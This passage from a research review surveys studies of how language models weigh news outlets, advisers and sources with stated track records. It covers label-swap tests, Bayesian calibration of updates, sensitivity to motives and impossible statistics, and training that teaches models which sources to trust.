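*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used this design on twelve models from 2024 and early 2025. Most were small: GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, and compact versions of Llama, Phi, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each model was given two news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and had to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. Similar tests used research papers labelled with journals and products labelled with online shops.

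The larger models had clear preferences, especially among news outlets, and they mostly ranked the outlets similarly. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned from much of the same web text. If so, an analyst who asks three models about an exile group and gets the same answer has much less than three independent opinions.

She also can't find out what a model prefers by asking it. Khan and colleagues found that the models' stated rankings varied widely in how well they matched their actual choices. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini favoured news accounts with fewer followers, but it tended to choose stories from accounts with more.

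Some preferences were sensible. Models chose the New England Journal of Medicine's label 96 per cent of the time for medical papers but 19 per cent of the time for papers on computer vision. Other preferences depended on which form of a source's name the model saw. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time under its full name and 53 per cent of the time under its handle on X, which suggests that models could often choose an impostor with a convincing name.

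These percentages measure how consistently a model prefers a source, so they can make a slight preference look overwhelming. The models had to pick one of two equivalent texts, and the researchers had turned off random variation in the answers. A model that only slightly preferred one outlet could therefore pick it every time.

Khan and colleagues also tested the models on real news from AllSides, an aggregator that groups articles on the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The models had to choose one article for each of 3,855 events. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, but they often chose right-leaning articles when the researchers put those outlets' names on them. Telling the models not to favour any news source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for the left and centre.

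Newer models still have these preferences. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on web searches for products, hotels and research papers. Real search results differ in quality, so the researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same place in the list. Every model favoured some websites and avoided others. Ten favoured Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia.

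The preferences could also outweigh quality. Song and colleagues examined pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the model chose just one of them. The typical model chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from an avoided one, but only 2 per cent of the time when the sites were reversed. Swapping only the site names on matched items raised the favoured name's share in every model and every kind of search, although three of the 36 differences could be due to chance. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones. But preferences among hotel websites may be a poor guide to how these models treat news outlets or exile groups.

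### Officials, individuals and repeated claims

For *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented government agencies, local newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts to use as sources, so that the fame and politics of real outlets would not affect the results. They gave 13 models from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families two tables with different values for one fact, such as an imaginary person's date of birth. They measured how much naming the sources shifted the probability of each answer.

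Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual, and government agencies ranked first overall, followed by newspapers. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, although the tables contained nothing that could answer the question.

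A government registry is a sensible source for a date of birth, but the government would be a bad source on the tractor factory, because that is where it has the strongest reason to lie. The agencies in the study had no stake in the facts, so the experiment can't show whether a model would stop favouring officials who had a stake.

Repetition reversed the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a claim from social media, the least favoured kind of source, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

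| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift from the original preference, in percentage points | Source that models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| In two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 | Social media |
| In two identical tables from one account | 30.0 | Social media |
| In one table that named both accounts | 6.2 | Government |

According to the theory section, a second copy from the same account should change nothing, while a second account might add a little if it had its own information. But the models shifted their preferences a lot in response to duplicate text and hardly at all in response to a different account name. Telling them to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. A model that searches the web and finds the exiles' announcement on two sites could make the same mistake.

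### Authors' nationality and models' home countries

A source label can also change how a model rates an argument. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, once with no author named and once under each of nine labels, such as "a person from China". The final version appeared in Science Advances in November 2025.

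With no author named, average agreement was above 90 per cent for nearly every pairing of models. Labelling the author as Chinese lowered agreement in all four models. The effect was largest for statements on international politics, where agreement fell by 24 points in DeepSeek, 14 in Grok and 3 in o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.5 points could be due to chance. The University of Zurich's press summary, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, reports an effect of "up to 75 percent" for DeepSeek on topics such as Taiwan, which is an extreme case.

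A general prejudice against Chinese people would not explain the whole pattern. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements labelled as Chinese and slightly less with those labelled as American. On health care, it was the American label that lowered agreement. Grok's agreement with one statement in favour of universal public health care fell from 95 per cent to 0 when the statement was attributed to "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale suggest that the models expected people to share their government's position and agreed less with statements that didn't match it. The models' written explanations support this, though such explanations do not always reflect what produced an answer.

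If that is right, the models gave less weight to statements against interest when they should have given them more. A Chinese citizen who argues for Taiwan's independence contradicts the official line and may be punished for it, so the argument is stronger evidence of sincerity than it would be from an outsider. However, the study measured agreement with opinions, and a model might handle a factual admission better.

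*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reports a March 2025 test in which DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral rated six world leaders and several countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek, which is Chinese, rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, and higher still in simplified Chinese. But it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and Taiwan and Japan above China. Mistral, which is French, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. These results give only mixed support for home-country bias, so a model's nationality is a poor guide to which side it will favour.

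The researchers next assigned GPT-4o and DeepSeek an opinion of each leader and asked them about false claims. A more favourable opinion made the models agree more with flattering falsehoods, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears. Their responses to hostile falsehoods were less predictable, and GPT-4o's depended much less on the assigned opinion. These results show the effect of a favourable opinion supplied in the prompt. They are weaker evidence about the opinions a model starts with, and none of the questions attributed a claim to a source.

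### News brands inside a model

*Brand-as-Memory* measured how an outlet's name affects models' judgments of credibility, then traced the effect through a model's internal layers. It tested seven models that read images, from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, LLaVA and SmolVLM families. The researchers made screenshots of news articles, changed only the masthead, and asked the models whether each showed "a credible, trustworthy news source".

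In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they studied most closely, the probability of "yes" ranged from over 99 per cent for The New York Times to about 1 per cent for the National Enquirer. They also wrote a well-sourced and a poorly sourced version of each article. The poorly sourced version scored the equivalent of 83 per cent under a reputable masthead, while the well-sourced version scored 27 per cent under a tabloid one. By their measure, the outlet mattered about 1.8 times as much as the evidence.

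*Brand-as-Memory* treats this as excessive deference, because the same model could tell well-sourced articles from poorly sourced ones when the researchers asked about the sourcing. But the credibility question was about the source, and someone who sees one well-sourced article in the National Enquirer can reasonably continue to distrust the newspaper. Asking whether the article's claims were true would have been a fairer test.

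To find where the judgment forms, the researchers ran the model with two different mastheads and copied its internal state from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Copying the early layers changed almost nothing. From the 19th of 28 layers onward, the answer began to follow the copied masthead. An InternVL model showed the same shift at about the same relative depth. The evidence affected the answer through the same layers, so the masthead seems to outweigh it by being a larger signal in a shared calculation. This is good evidence that the masthead helps produce the verdict, but it does not show whether the model is prejudiced, because a well-founded judgment of an outlet could work through the same layers.

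One sentence telling the Qwen model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the masthead's advantage by 89 per cent, whereas Khan and colleagues' instruction had failed. The models and tasks differed, but the wording may matter too, since "judge by the evidence" gives a model something to use in place of the outlet. Similarly, Song and colleagues found that shopping agents barely changed their choices when told that a web address had no relation to price, but telling them that the less favoured retailer was usually cheap lowered the favoured one's share by 7 to 23 points.

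### When a preference is a fault

A label swap shows that the name affects the answer, but the effect isn't necessarily a mistake, because a source's record can justify giving the same words more or less weight. People also respond to labels for worse reasons. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels about who wrote an argument swayed people's judgments of its logic more than models' judgments.

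A model might favour an outlet because of its accuracy, its good reputation, its politics, or how often its name appears in the training data. A label swap would give the same result in all four cases, so distinguishing between them requires other experimental designs.

The easiest explanation to check is that models prefer the outlets named most often in their training text. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high. This rules out only the simplest version of the explanation, because an outlet's name could still be common in documents without that phrase. Later training also affects preferences. Two models built on the same version of Llama preferred markedly different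 sources after different companies finished training them.

Schuster and colleagues' study used invented sources, which had no fame, party or past record, so the models' preference for government agencies must come from what they had learned about kinds of source. Song and colleagues trained models on examples in which a made-up shop usually had the better product, and the models came to prefer that shop. A preference can therefore start as a fair summary of a source's record and persist where it no longer helps.

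The effect of an outlet's politics is harder to isolate, because when Khan and colleagues swapped a left-leaning outlet's name for a right-leaning one's, they also changed how famous the outlet was and possibly how accurate. A fair test would need pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same error rate and similar fame. The researchers say they don't know why the preferences arise and take no position on whether they are desirable.

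To separate accuracy from reputation, researchers could test how a model weighs claims from an obscure exile group that was right about eight sites in ten and a famous one that was right about four in ten. If the model had all the inspection reports in its training data and still gave the famous group's next claim more weight, it would be relying on reputation.

Missing information also makes these preferences harder to judge. When a product listing omitted the price, Song and colleagues saw agents reason that a favoured retailer was usually cheap, which is a legitimate inference if it's true. Adding the same suitable price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested, by between 3 and 28 points, but every model still chose the favoured retailer's product at least 59 per cent of the time. Delivery or quality might justify some of the remaining preference, but probably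 not that of one Qwen model, which still chose the favoured retailer's product 94 per cent of the time.

### Ratings as a measure of accuracy

Hardly anyone has checked enough individual claims to give each news outlet an error rate, so researchers compare models' preferences with ratings of the outlets. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on social media, describes the ratings produced by NewsGuard, a company whose trained journalists score outlets on nine criteria. The scores are stable over time and agree with other organisations' ratings, but they don't measure the accuracy of particular articles. Some criteria cover openness, such as whether a site discloses its owner, so an outlet can lose points without printing anything false.

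Conservative politicians in the United States have accused NewsGuard of marking down outlets on the right, which the company denies. Agreement between raters can't settle the dispute, because they might share a political lean. In *Brand-as-Memory*, the Qwen model's ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, which centre on the English-speaking world. But the comparison covered only eight outlets, and the plausible range for the correlation was 0.26 to 1. In the most instructive disagreement, the model ranked the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror and the raters did the reverse, but either could be wrong.

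In an Icelandic example, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined which news outlets an AI information service cited. Of the references that could be matched to an audience survey, 57 per cent went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, so models' citations don't always lean left. Experts who reviewed the answers most often objected to outlets whose audiences were right-leaning and nationalist. If the service dropped those outlets, it would look more reliable to the experts and more biased to the outlets' readers, and both groups could be right.

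One proposed remedy is to recruit raters from across the political spectrum. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* how their company, Forum AI, does this. Two experts applied the company's written standards for source quality to the same AI-generated news answers, and their agreement on two measures was 0.83 and 0.69 out of 1. Those scores are respectable, but the company is assessing its own method.

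A better standard would compare models' preferences with each outlet's error rate. Checkers with different politics could measure that rate by judging a random sample of the outlet's claims with its name removed. For a simpler test that an analyst can run today, the University of Zurich suggests asking a model the same question with and without the source's name. If the answer about the tractor factory changes when the exiles are named, she can check whether their record of four sites in ten justifies the change.

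## Tests of whether language models change their answers by the right amount

Researchers need more than label swaps to test whether a source changes a model's answer by the right amount. They record the answer before and after the model reads the source's claim, then compare the change with a standard, such as an expert rating of the source or the result of Bayes' rule. Many of these tests measure source discernment, which means changing an answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.

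### News sites of known reliability

The largest test, Learn2Discern, comes from *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. In one trial, the researchers ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then multiply the true figure by a third, a half, one, two or three, attribute the result to a news site, and ask the model again. Suppose the true figure is 40 per cent, the model first answers 50, and the site's figure is 20. If the model then answers 35, its update is 15 percentage points.

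The researchers ran nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models and 132 news sites. The sites came in equal numbers from six groups, which let the researchers separate the effect of a site's reliability from that of its popularity. They measured source discernment as the rank correlation between the size of a model's update and the site's reliability score, which combined ratings from several organisations. This correlation averaged 0.03, where 0 means no relationship, and the best models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, reached only 0.06. The correlation between update size and popularity was 0.07.

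These correlations make the models look slightly worse than they are. They pool questions whose answers differ greatly in size, so even a perfectly discerning model would score well below 1. But a fairer comparison, between trials with the same question and the same multiplier, gives almost the same result. Models made the larger update for the more reliable site 51 or 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Ties counted as half, which pulls this figure towards 50. Even if half of the pairs were ties, models would have made the larger update for the more reliable site in only 52 to 54 per cent of the rest.

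The researchers also tested whether the models were misjudging the sites or failing to use their judgments. They had the models rate each site from 0 to 1 before answering, and told them to update more for reliable sites. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the expert scores, which suggests they were partly accurate. Source discernment rose to 0.089 when measured against the expert scores and 0.46 when measured against the models' own ratings. The researchers conclude that models underuse even their own judgments.

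The correlation of 0.46 may still overstate how much a model's opinion of a site affected its answer, because each model saw the claim before it rated the site. A model that found a claim absurd could keep its answer and give the site a low rating, whatever it had thought of the site before. If the ratings had depended only on the site, correlations of 0.46 and 0.41 would imply a correlation of roughly 0.19 between updates and expert scores, about twice what the researchers found.

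The models might also have treated the claims as hearsay, since the basic prompt only asserted that a site had said something. To test this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that the models themselves had searched the web and found the claim on the site. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Newer models were better at moving towards true claims but not at judging sources. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model tested, had a source discernment of 0.03, half that of GPT-4o. At least one much newer model does far better when it is given a source's record.

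The invented claims are a more lasting limitation. A site's general score may be a poor guide to the accuracy of its figures for teachers and pupils in Haiti in 1984, and no site published the claims. A model that recognises a tripled figure as false should reject it whoever reported it, so the site's reputation should affect its answer less. A test of an exile group would be more convincing if it used claims the group had really made.

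Models also handled outside claims best on subjects where their first answers were accurate. Across 65 combinations of model and question set, the accuracy of first answers correlated at 0.58 with the ratio of good updates to bad ones. Analysts need the most help with the subjects models know least about, such as a secret weapons site.

### Allowing for motives

A reliability score doesn't measure what a source gains by speaking. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on recommendations of credit cards, houses and medicines that Oktar and colleagues had used with people. Each model rated how much it trusted four kinds of adviser, how attractive the adviser would find each of four rewards, and how good the product was after each recommendation. The researchers put the trust and reward ratings into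 the Bayesian model of an ideal listener and compared its predictions with the product ratings.

GPT-4o's ratings correlated 0.91 with the ideal listener's, and three other large models scored between 0.79 and 0.88. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.71, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the adviser addressed it directly but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice, as a model working for an analyst would be.

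A high correlation means that a model discounts the right advisers more than the others, but its discounts could still be the wrong size. The correlation could be 1 even if every discount were a third as large as it should be. A model could also get a high correlation by using a crude rule like the one that fitted people's answers equally well.

The models did much worse with real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three models about the product's quality and the channel's gain and trustworthiness. Correlations between their answers and the ideal listener's ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31, and the improvement was statistically clear in 8 of 12 comparisons. With that sentence, the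 fit was generally better for short transcripts than for long ones, so irrelevant material may distract the models.

Some of the drop probably comes from the choice of videos. Every channel had a sponsor, so motives varied less than in the written scenarios, and correlations tend to shrink when there is less variation. The low scores are evidence that the models' ratings were inconsistent with one another. They don't show that advertisers fooled the models, because nobody checked whether the products were any good.

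Wu and colleagues also tested whether models treat advice differently from information that a source didn't mean to share. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue dots than yellow dots a picture contained, then saw either another player's advice or that player's secretly observed answer. Both models moved further towards the observed answer, much as an analyst might give more weight to an intercepted memo than to a press release. When prompted to reason step by step, they gave more weight to both kinds of information. In three of four cases they moved more than 60 per cent of the way to the other player's number, compared with about 35 per cent for people in the original experiment.

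### Sources with a stated success rate

If a prompt gives a source's success rate, Bayes' rule gives the correct update exactly. Suppose a question has four options and the source is right with probability *r*, choosing at random among the three wrong options when it errs. The likelihood ratio for the option it names is then

*r* / ((1 − *r*)/3) = 3*r*/(1 − *r*)

At 25 per cent accuracy, which is pure guessing, the ratio is 1 and the model shouldn't change its answer. At 95 per cent the ratio is 57. At 5 per cent it is about 0.16, so the model should shift away from whichever answer the source names.

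Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared the answers of two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, with this formula. They sampled hundreds of answers to each question to estimate how a hint changed the odds of the option it named. Raising the source's stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should have multiplied those odds by 361, but it multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the named option even when the prompt described the source as no better than chance or as never right.

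A hint attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds by about half in both models. A hint from the user's dog raised them at least sevenfold, and in one case Qwen's written reasoning included "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The models moved away from an option when a professor said it was *not* the answer, so they could use negative information, but they failed to infer it from a low success rate.

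An analyst would use a much larger model. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four such models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. After a model answered, the researchers repeated the question and added that "a source that is correct N% of the time" had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often models switched to that option after first answering correctly.

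| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Qwen switched its answer about a quarter of the time whatever the source's stated accuracy, which amounts to a flat discount that ignores the source's record. GPT-5.4 looks the most robust when the stated accuracy is 90 per cent, but it may have switched too rarely. It answered only 46 per cent of the questions correctly on its own, so a source that is right 90 per cent of the time should usually have changed its answer. However, the table covers only questions it had answered correctly, and higher confidence may have been justified on those. Ravikiran and Vohra don't call any of these switches excessive, because they didn't measure the models' confidence. Gemma switched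 more often as the stated accuracy rose, which is the pattern closest in shape to what Bayes' rule recommends.

The models were influenced more by a source's title than by its record of accuracy. When the prompt attributed the wrong option to "a subject expert", every model switched to it more often than when the prompt attributed it to a source with 90 per cent accuracy. Gemma switched to the expert's answer 66 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 17 per cent. Across the four models, 41.1 per cent of right answers changed when an expert disagreed, compared with 12.5 per cent when a majority of other people did. A partisan group might therefore sway such models more by calling its spokesman an expert than by having a good record.

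The models may have doubted the percentages because the prompts didn't explain who had measured them. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses more believable prompts, in which the source's success rate comes from independently checked forecasts.

### Impossible statistics

A partisan report often comes with evidence, and a reader can sometimes judge that evidence without knowing the source. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, an analyst described a sound method but gave impossible results. For example, he surveyed 2,400 customers and reported a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 per cent. A correct interval for that sample would be about 3.5 points wide, nearly sixty times as wide as his.

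All six models identified this flaw at least 95 per cent of the time when they saw the claim alone and were told to review its statistics. But under those instructions they also criticised every valid claim, so Pradhan and Goley counted a detection only if the model named the specific flaw.

In the chat, the researchers measured the analyst's influence on a scale where 0 means the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources and 1 means it matched the analyst's. Adding impossible statistics to his method should not have increased his influence, but when nobody else agreed with him, it did so by about 74 per cent as much as adding valid ones.

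The three scenarios behind that average differ a lot. In the customer scenario, three of the six models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4) gave the analyst almost exactly the same share of influence whether the analyst cited impossible statistics or none. In a scenario about advertising, most models couldn't find the flaw even when they saw the claim alone, so they couldn't take it into account. The clearest failure was in a scenario about disease, where the analyst reported a correlation too high for the measurements involved. Opus found that flaw 96 per cent of the time when it saw the claim alone, yet in the chat the analyst's share of influence was higher with the impossible figure (84 per cent) than with a valid one (75 per cent).

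Models sometimes noticed a problem with the analyst's claim and endorsed the analyst anyway. In the customer scenario, they questioned the impossible interval in their written reasoning in 12 to 29 per cent of cases, and still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of those. In one case, Sonnet decided to give the analyst significant weight "despite the suspiciously tight CI" and settled on 52 to 55 per cent, when the analyst had said 49 and the others about 82.

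The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell from the internal activity of two open models whether a claim's statistics were valid or impossible. A classifier trained on one scenario usually worked on another when the claim appeared alone, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the claim appeared among four sources. This suggests that those models often weren't checking the numbers in the chat.

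Pradhan and Goley then tried to restore the checking with instructions. A general request to think critically did not help. Their most detailed prompt listed the exact statistical checks to make, which a real user could not write without already knowing the flaw. The table shows the analyst's influence with and without this checklist.

| Model | Impossible statistics, without → with checklist | Valid statistics, without → with checklist |
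|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket scepticism, because every model that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less weight to valid ones. That description fits Sonnet, which cut the influence of sound evidence by over 40 per cent, but it overstates the problem in GPT-5.4, which cut the influence of impossible statistics by almost half and barely reduced that of valid ones. The gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, so the checklist helped them tell good evidence from bad. But it often also changed how much weight they gave statistics overall, lowering it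 in some models and raising it in others.

### Records that models recognise but don't use

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested separately whether models recognize which source has the better record and whether they use that record when choosing which source to believe. In its scenarios, two sources disagree about a fact, such as where something is. One has been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record. In separate conversations, they asked which report it would back, then swapped the two records and asked again.

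The rule for short records in the theory section gives these sources estimated accuracies of 0.8 and 0.5, which makes the better source's report four times as likely to be the true one. A model with no other information should always choose the better source's report, so swapping the records should always reverse its choice. The table gives results for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of exchanging the records, in percentage points |
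|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

Every model in the table could say which record was better, so ignorance can't explain the low scores. GPT-6 Sol's perfect score is the best evidence that poor source discernment isn't inherent to language models. This task was easier than Learn2Discern, however, because the prompt contained the records and the model didn't have to recall a news site's reputation.

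The models that ignored records did respond to whether reports came from separate observations. Zhang and colleagues tested for circular reporting by comparing two messengers who passed on the same original observation with two who passed on separate ones. The change shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points, Qwen3.5-27B's by 59 and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report had little effect (2 points), and so did adding a second messenger with the same observation (6 points).

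This is a much better result than Schuster and colleagues' finding that duplicated text could overturn a model's preference for a government source. The difference is probably because Zhang and colleagues' scenarios stated where each report came from. Even with that information, a model's sensitivity to independence can depend on how the problem is laid out. GPT-6 Sol's sensitivity fell to less than 1 point in another set of scenarios.

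Instructions made some models use what they knew. When the researchers restated the relevant facts just before the question, the effect of exchanging the records rose from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts as a ledger didn't clearly change the effect. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it by a further 39 and 47 points, respectively, to about 65 in both models. With the rule, the models still answered correctly every time a trusted record settled the matter, so it didn't make them doubt everything.

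A smaller Qwen model's answers still did not reflect the records, although the rule made the answers more sensitive to independence. The researchers tried these instructions only on Qwen models in invented scenarios, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

### Trust carried from one subject to another

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested whether models use a source's record on one subject to judge its claims about others. Guan gave six models a log of river forecasts from an imaginary village, in which one villager had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. Each villager then endorsed explanations of other events. The explanations for a recurring fever, for example, were conditions in the goat pens and the spirits of a burial ground.

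All six models rated a new river forecast as more believable when it came from the better forecaster, by 16 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. Five of them also rated his claims about natural causes, such as the goat pens, 18 to 30 points higher, but his claims about spiritual causes at most 6 points higher. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, gave him almost no advantage on either kind of cause.

The models had rated the spiritual claims between 0 and 7 before anyone endorsed them, and these low ratings may have limited the effect of an endorsement. Guan therefore asked the models to answer as residents of a village where spirits exist, which raised the starting ratings to between 26 and 63. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still gave the better forecaster an advantage of about 25 points on natural causes and less than 10 on spiritual ones. DeepSeek-V3 showed a smaller gap in the same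 direction. The gap disappeared for Qwen3.5-27B, so that model's low starting ratings had probably caused it.

Five models limited their trust by subject, but they may have extended it to too many subjects. Forecasting a river well is weak evidence that someone knows what causes fevers, though it might show that he is careful and honest, which would justify some extra trust. GPT-5 gave the forecaster about as large an advantage on natural causes (20 points) as on the river itself (19). Models might likewise put extra trust in an exile group's claims about a minister's intentions because the group is good at locating buildings, although Guan didn't test a distinction that fine.

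The models' trust in a source also depended on how he explained his methods. When the better forecaster said that a river spirit guided him, rather than a marked post in the water, all six models trusted him less about natural causes, by roughly 5 to 18 points, even though his record was identical in both versions. Two models lowered their trust in him about as much when he claimed only an intuitive feel for the river, so they may have been reacting to a method that nobody could check.

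### Three failures that need different remedies

A model can misjudge a source, judge it correctly but fail to use that judgment in its answer, or doubt everything equally. Any of these errors can produce a bad answer about the tractor factory, where an accusation should raise the analyst's estimate from 0.30 to 0.39 and a denial should lower it to 0.10.

If a model estimates that the exiles accuse only 10 per cent of innocent factories, when the true rate is 60 per cent, it will raise the probability to 0.79 after an accusation. Its arithmetic is correct, but its estimate of the source's reliability is wrong. The analyst can find this error by asking the model to estimate the group's error rates, and can correct it by supplying the group's record. Telling the model to reason more carefully would not help, because it would still use the wrong rate.

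A model that fails to use its judgment may state both rates correctly and still answer 0.60. The analyst can detect this by changing the record in the prompt and checking whether the answer changes, as Zhang and colleagues did. Adding more information about the source probably won't be enough, since the model isn't using the information it already has. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, placing a rule for weighing evidence next to the question worked best. For a single yes-or-no claim, the analyst could also ask the model only for the two rates and do the multiplication herself.

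A model that doubts everything equally may stay at 0.30 after both the accusation and the denial. This will look like sensible caution in any test that contains only false claims, so the test must include true ones. This failure is the easiest to cause by accident, because telling a model to be suspicious can also reduce its trust in good reports.

General requests for care or balance tend to do little. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave three models web pages that disagreed on contentious questions and measured the share of claims in the models' answers that some pages supported and others contradicted. Asking for balance reduced that share only from 51 to 50 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, and the strongest version of the request raised it from 54 to 56 per cent for Qwen3-32B. The instructions that helped more specified what to consider, such as the speaker's incentives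 or the source's record.

These studies described sources by their accuracy, motives or methods, but none gave a model a source that errs in a known direction. A researcher could easily test this by listing ten of the exiles' past workforce figures, each about 50 per cent too high, beside the true ones, and then giving the model their new claim of 2,000. A model that halves the new figure or ignores it would be following a rule of thumb, while one that answers about 1,300 would have learned how the source errs.

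## Experiments in training models to judge sources

A user can put a rule for weighing evidence in a prompt, but she has to include it every time, and it may not work on the next model. Training could build the rule into a model permanently. Researchers have tried to teach models which sources to trust using four kinds of information: how well a source agrees with the rest of the training data, how it answered earlier questions, what reliability label it carries, and whether its claims turned out to be true.

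### Agreement with the rest of the training data

The idea that ordinary training could teach a model whom to trust comes from an experiment that first circulated in 2023. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used meaningless tags as sources, so that nothing the model had already read could affect its opinion of them. They worked with a model of 2.8 billion parameters and went through these steps:

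1. They took 4,000 famous people and gave each an alias, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". They wrote questions and answers that used only the alias, for example that xyz was a queen.
2. They wrote separate statements linking aliases to people. Each statement began with one of two tags, which were random strings of six characters. Under one tag the statements were always right. Under the other they were always wrong, so a statement might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers about abc did not fit him.
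3. They trained the model on the questions and the statements.
4. They trained it further on statements about new aliases, under both tags, with no questions. All the new statements were right.
5. They asked the model about the new aliases.

The model answered better when the alias had come with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions, each with fresh tags and aliases. Every statement in the second round of training was true, and the model learned to reproduce both kinds equally well, so nothing in that round rewarded it for relying more on statements with the reliable tag when it answered questions. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how much to learn from each source without being set that task.

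The effect grew with model size and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. It also depended on how well the tags predicted accuracy. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on which statements fitted the questions. When one tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent, the model absorbed the reliable tag's rare false statements more than the unreliable tag's rare true ones, even though the training questions showed which were which. It had learned to discount all of the unreliable tag's statements equally, from data in which this usually worked.

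The cause is unclear. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains it as inference, in which the model hypothesizes how reliable the source is to account for the examples it has seen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a more mechanical account. After the first round, a training step on a statement tagged reliable also tended to push the model's answers to related questions in the same direction, and a step on a statement tagged unreliable did so less. In their standard set-up, they could not tell from the model's internal activity as it answered a question which tag had come with the alias. If this carries over to large models, a model might have absorbed less of what exiles say and be unable to report that it did so because the speakers were exiles.

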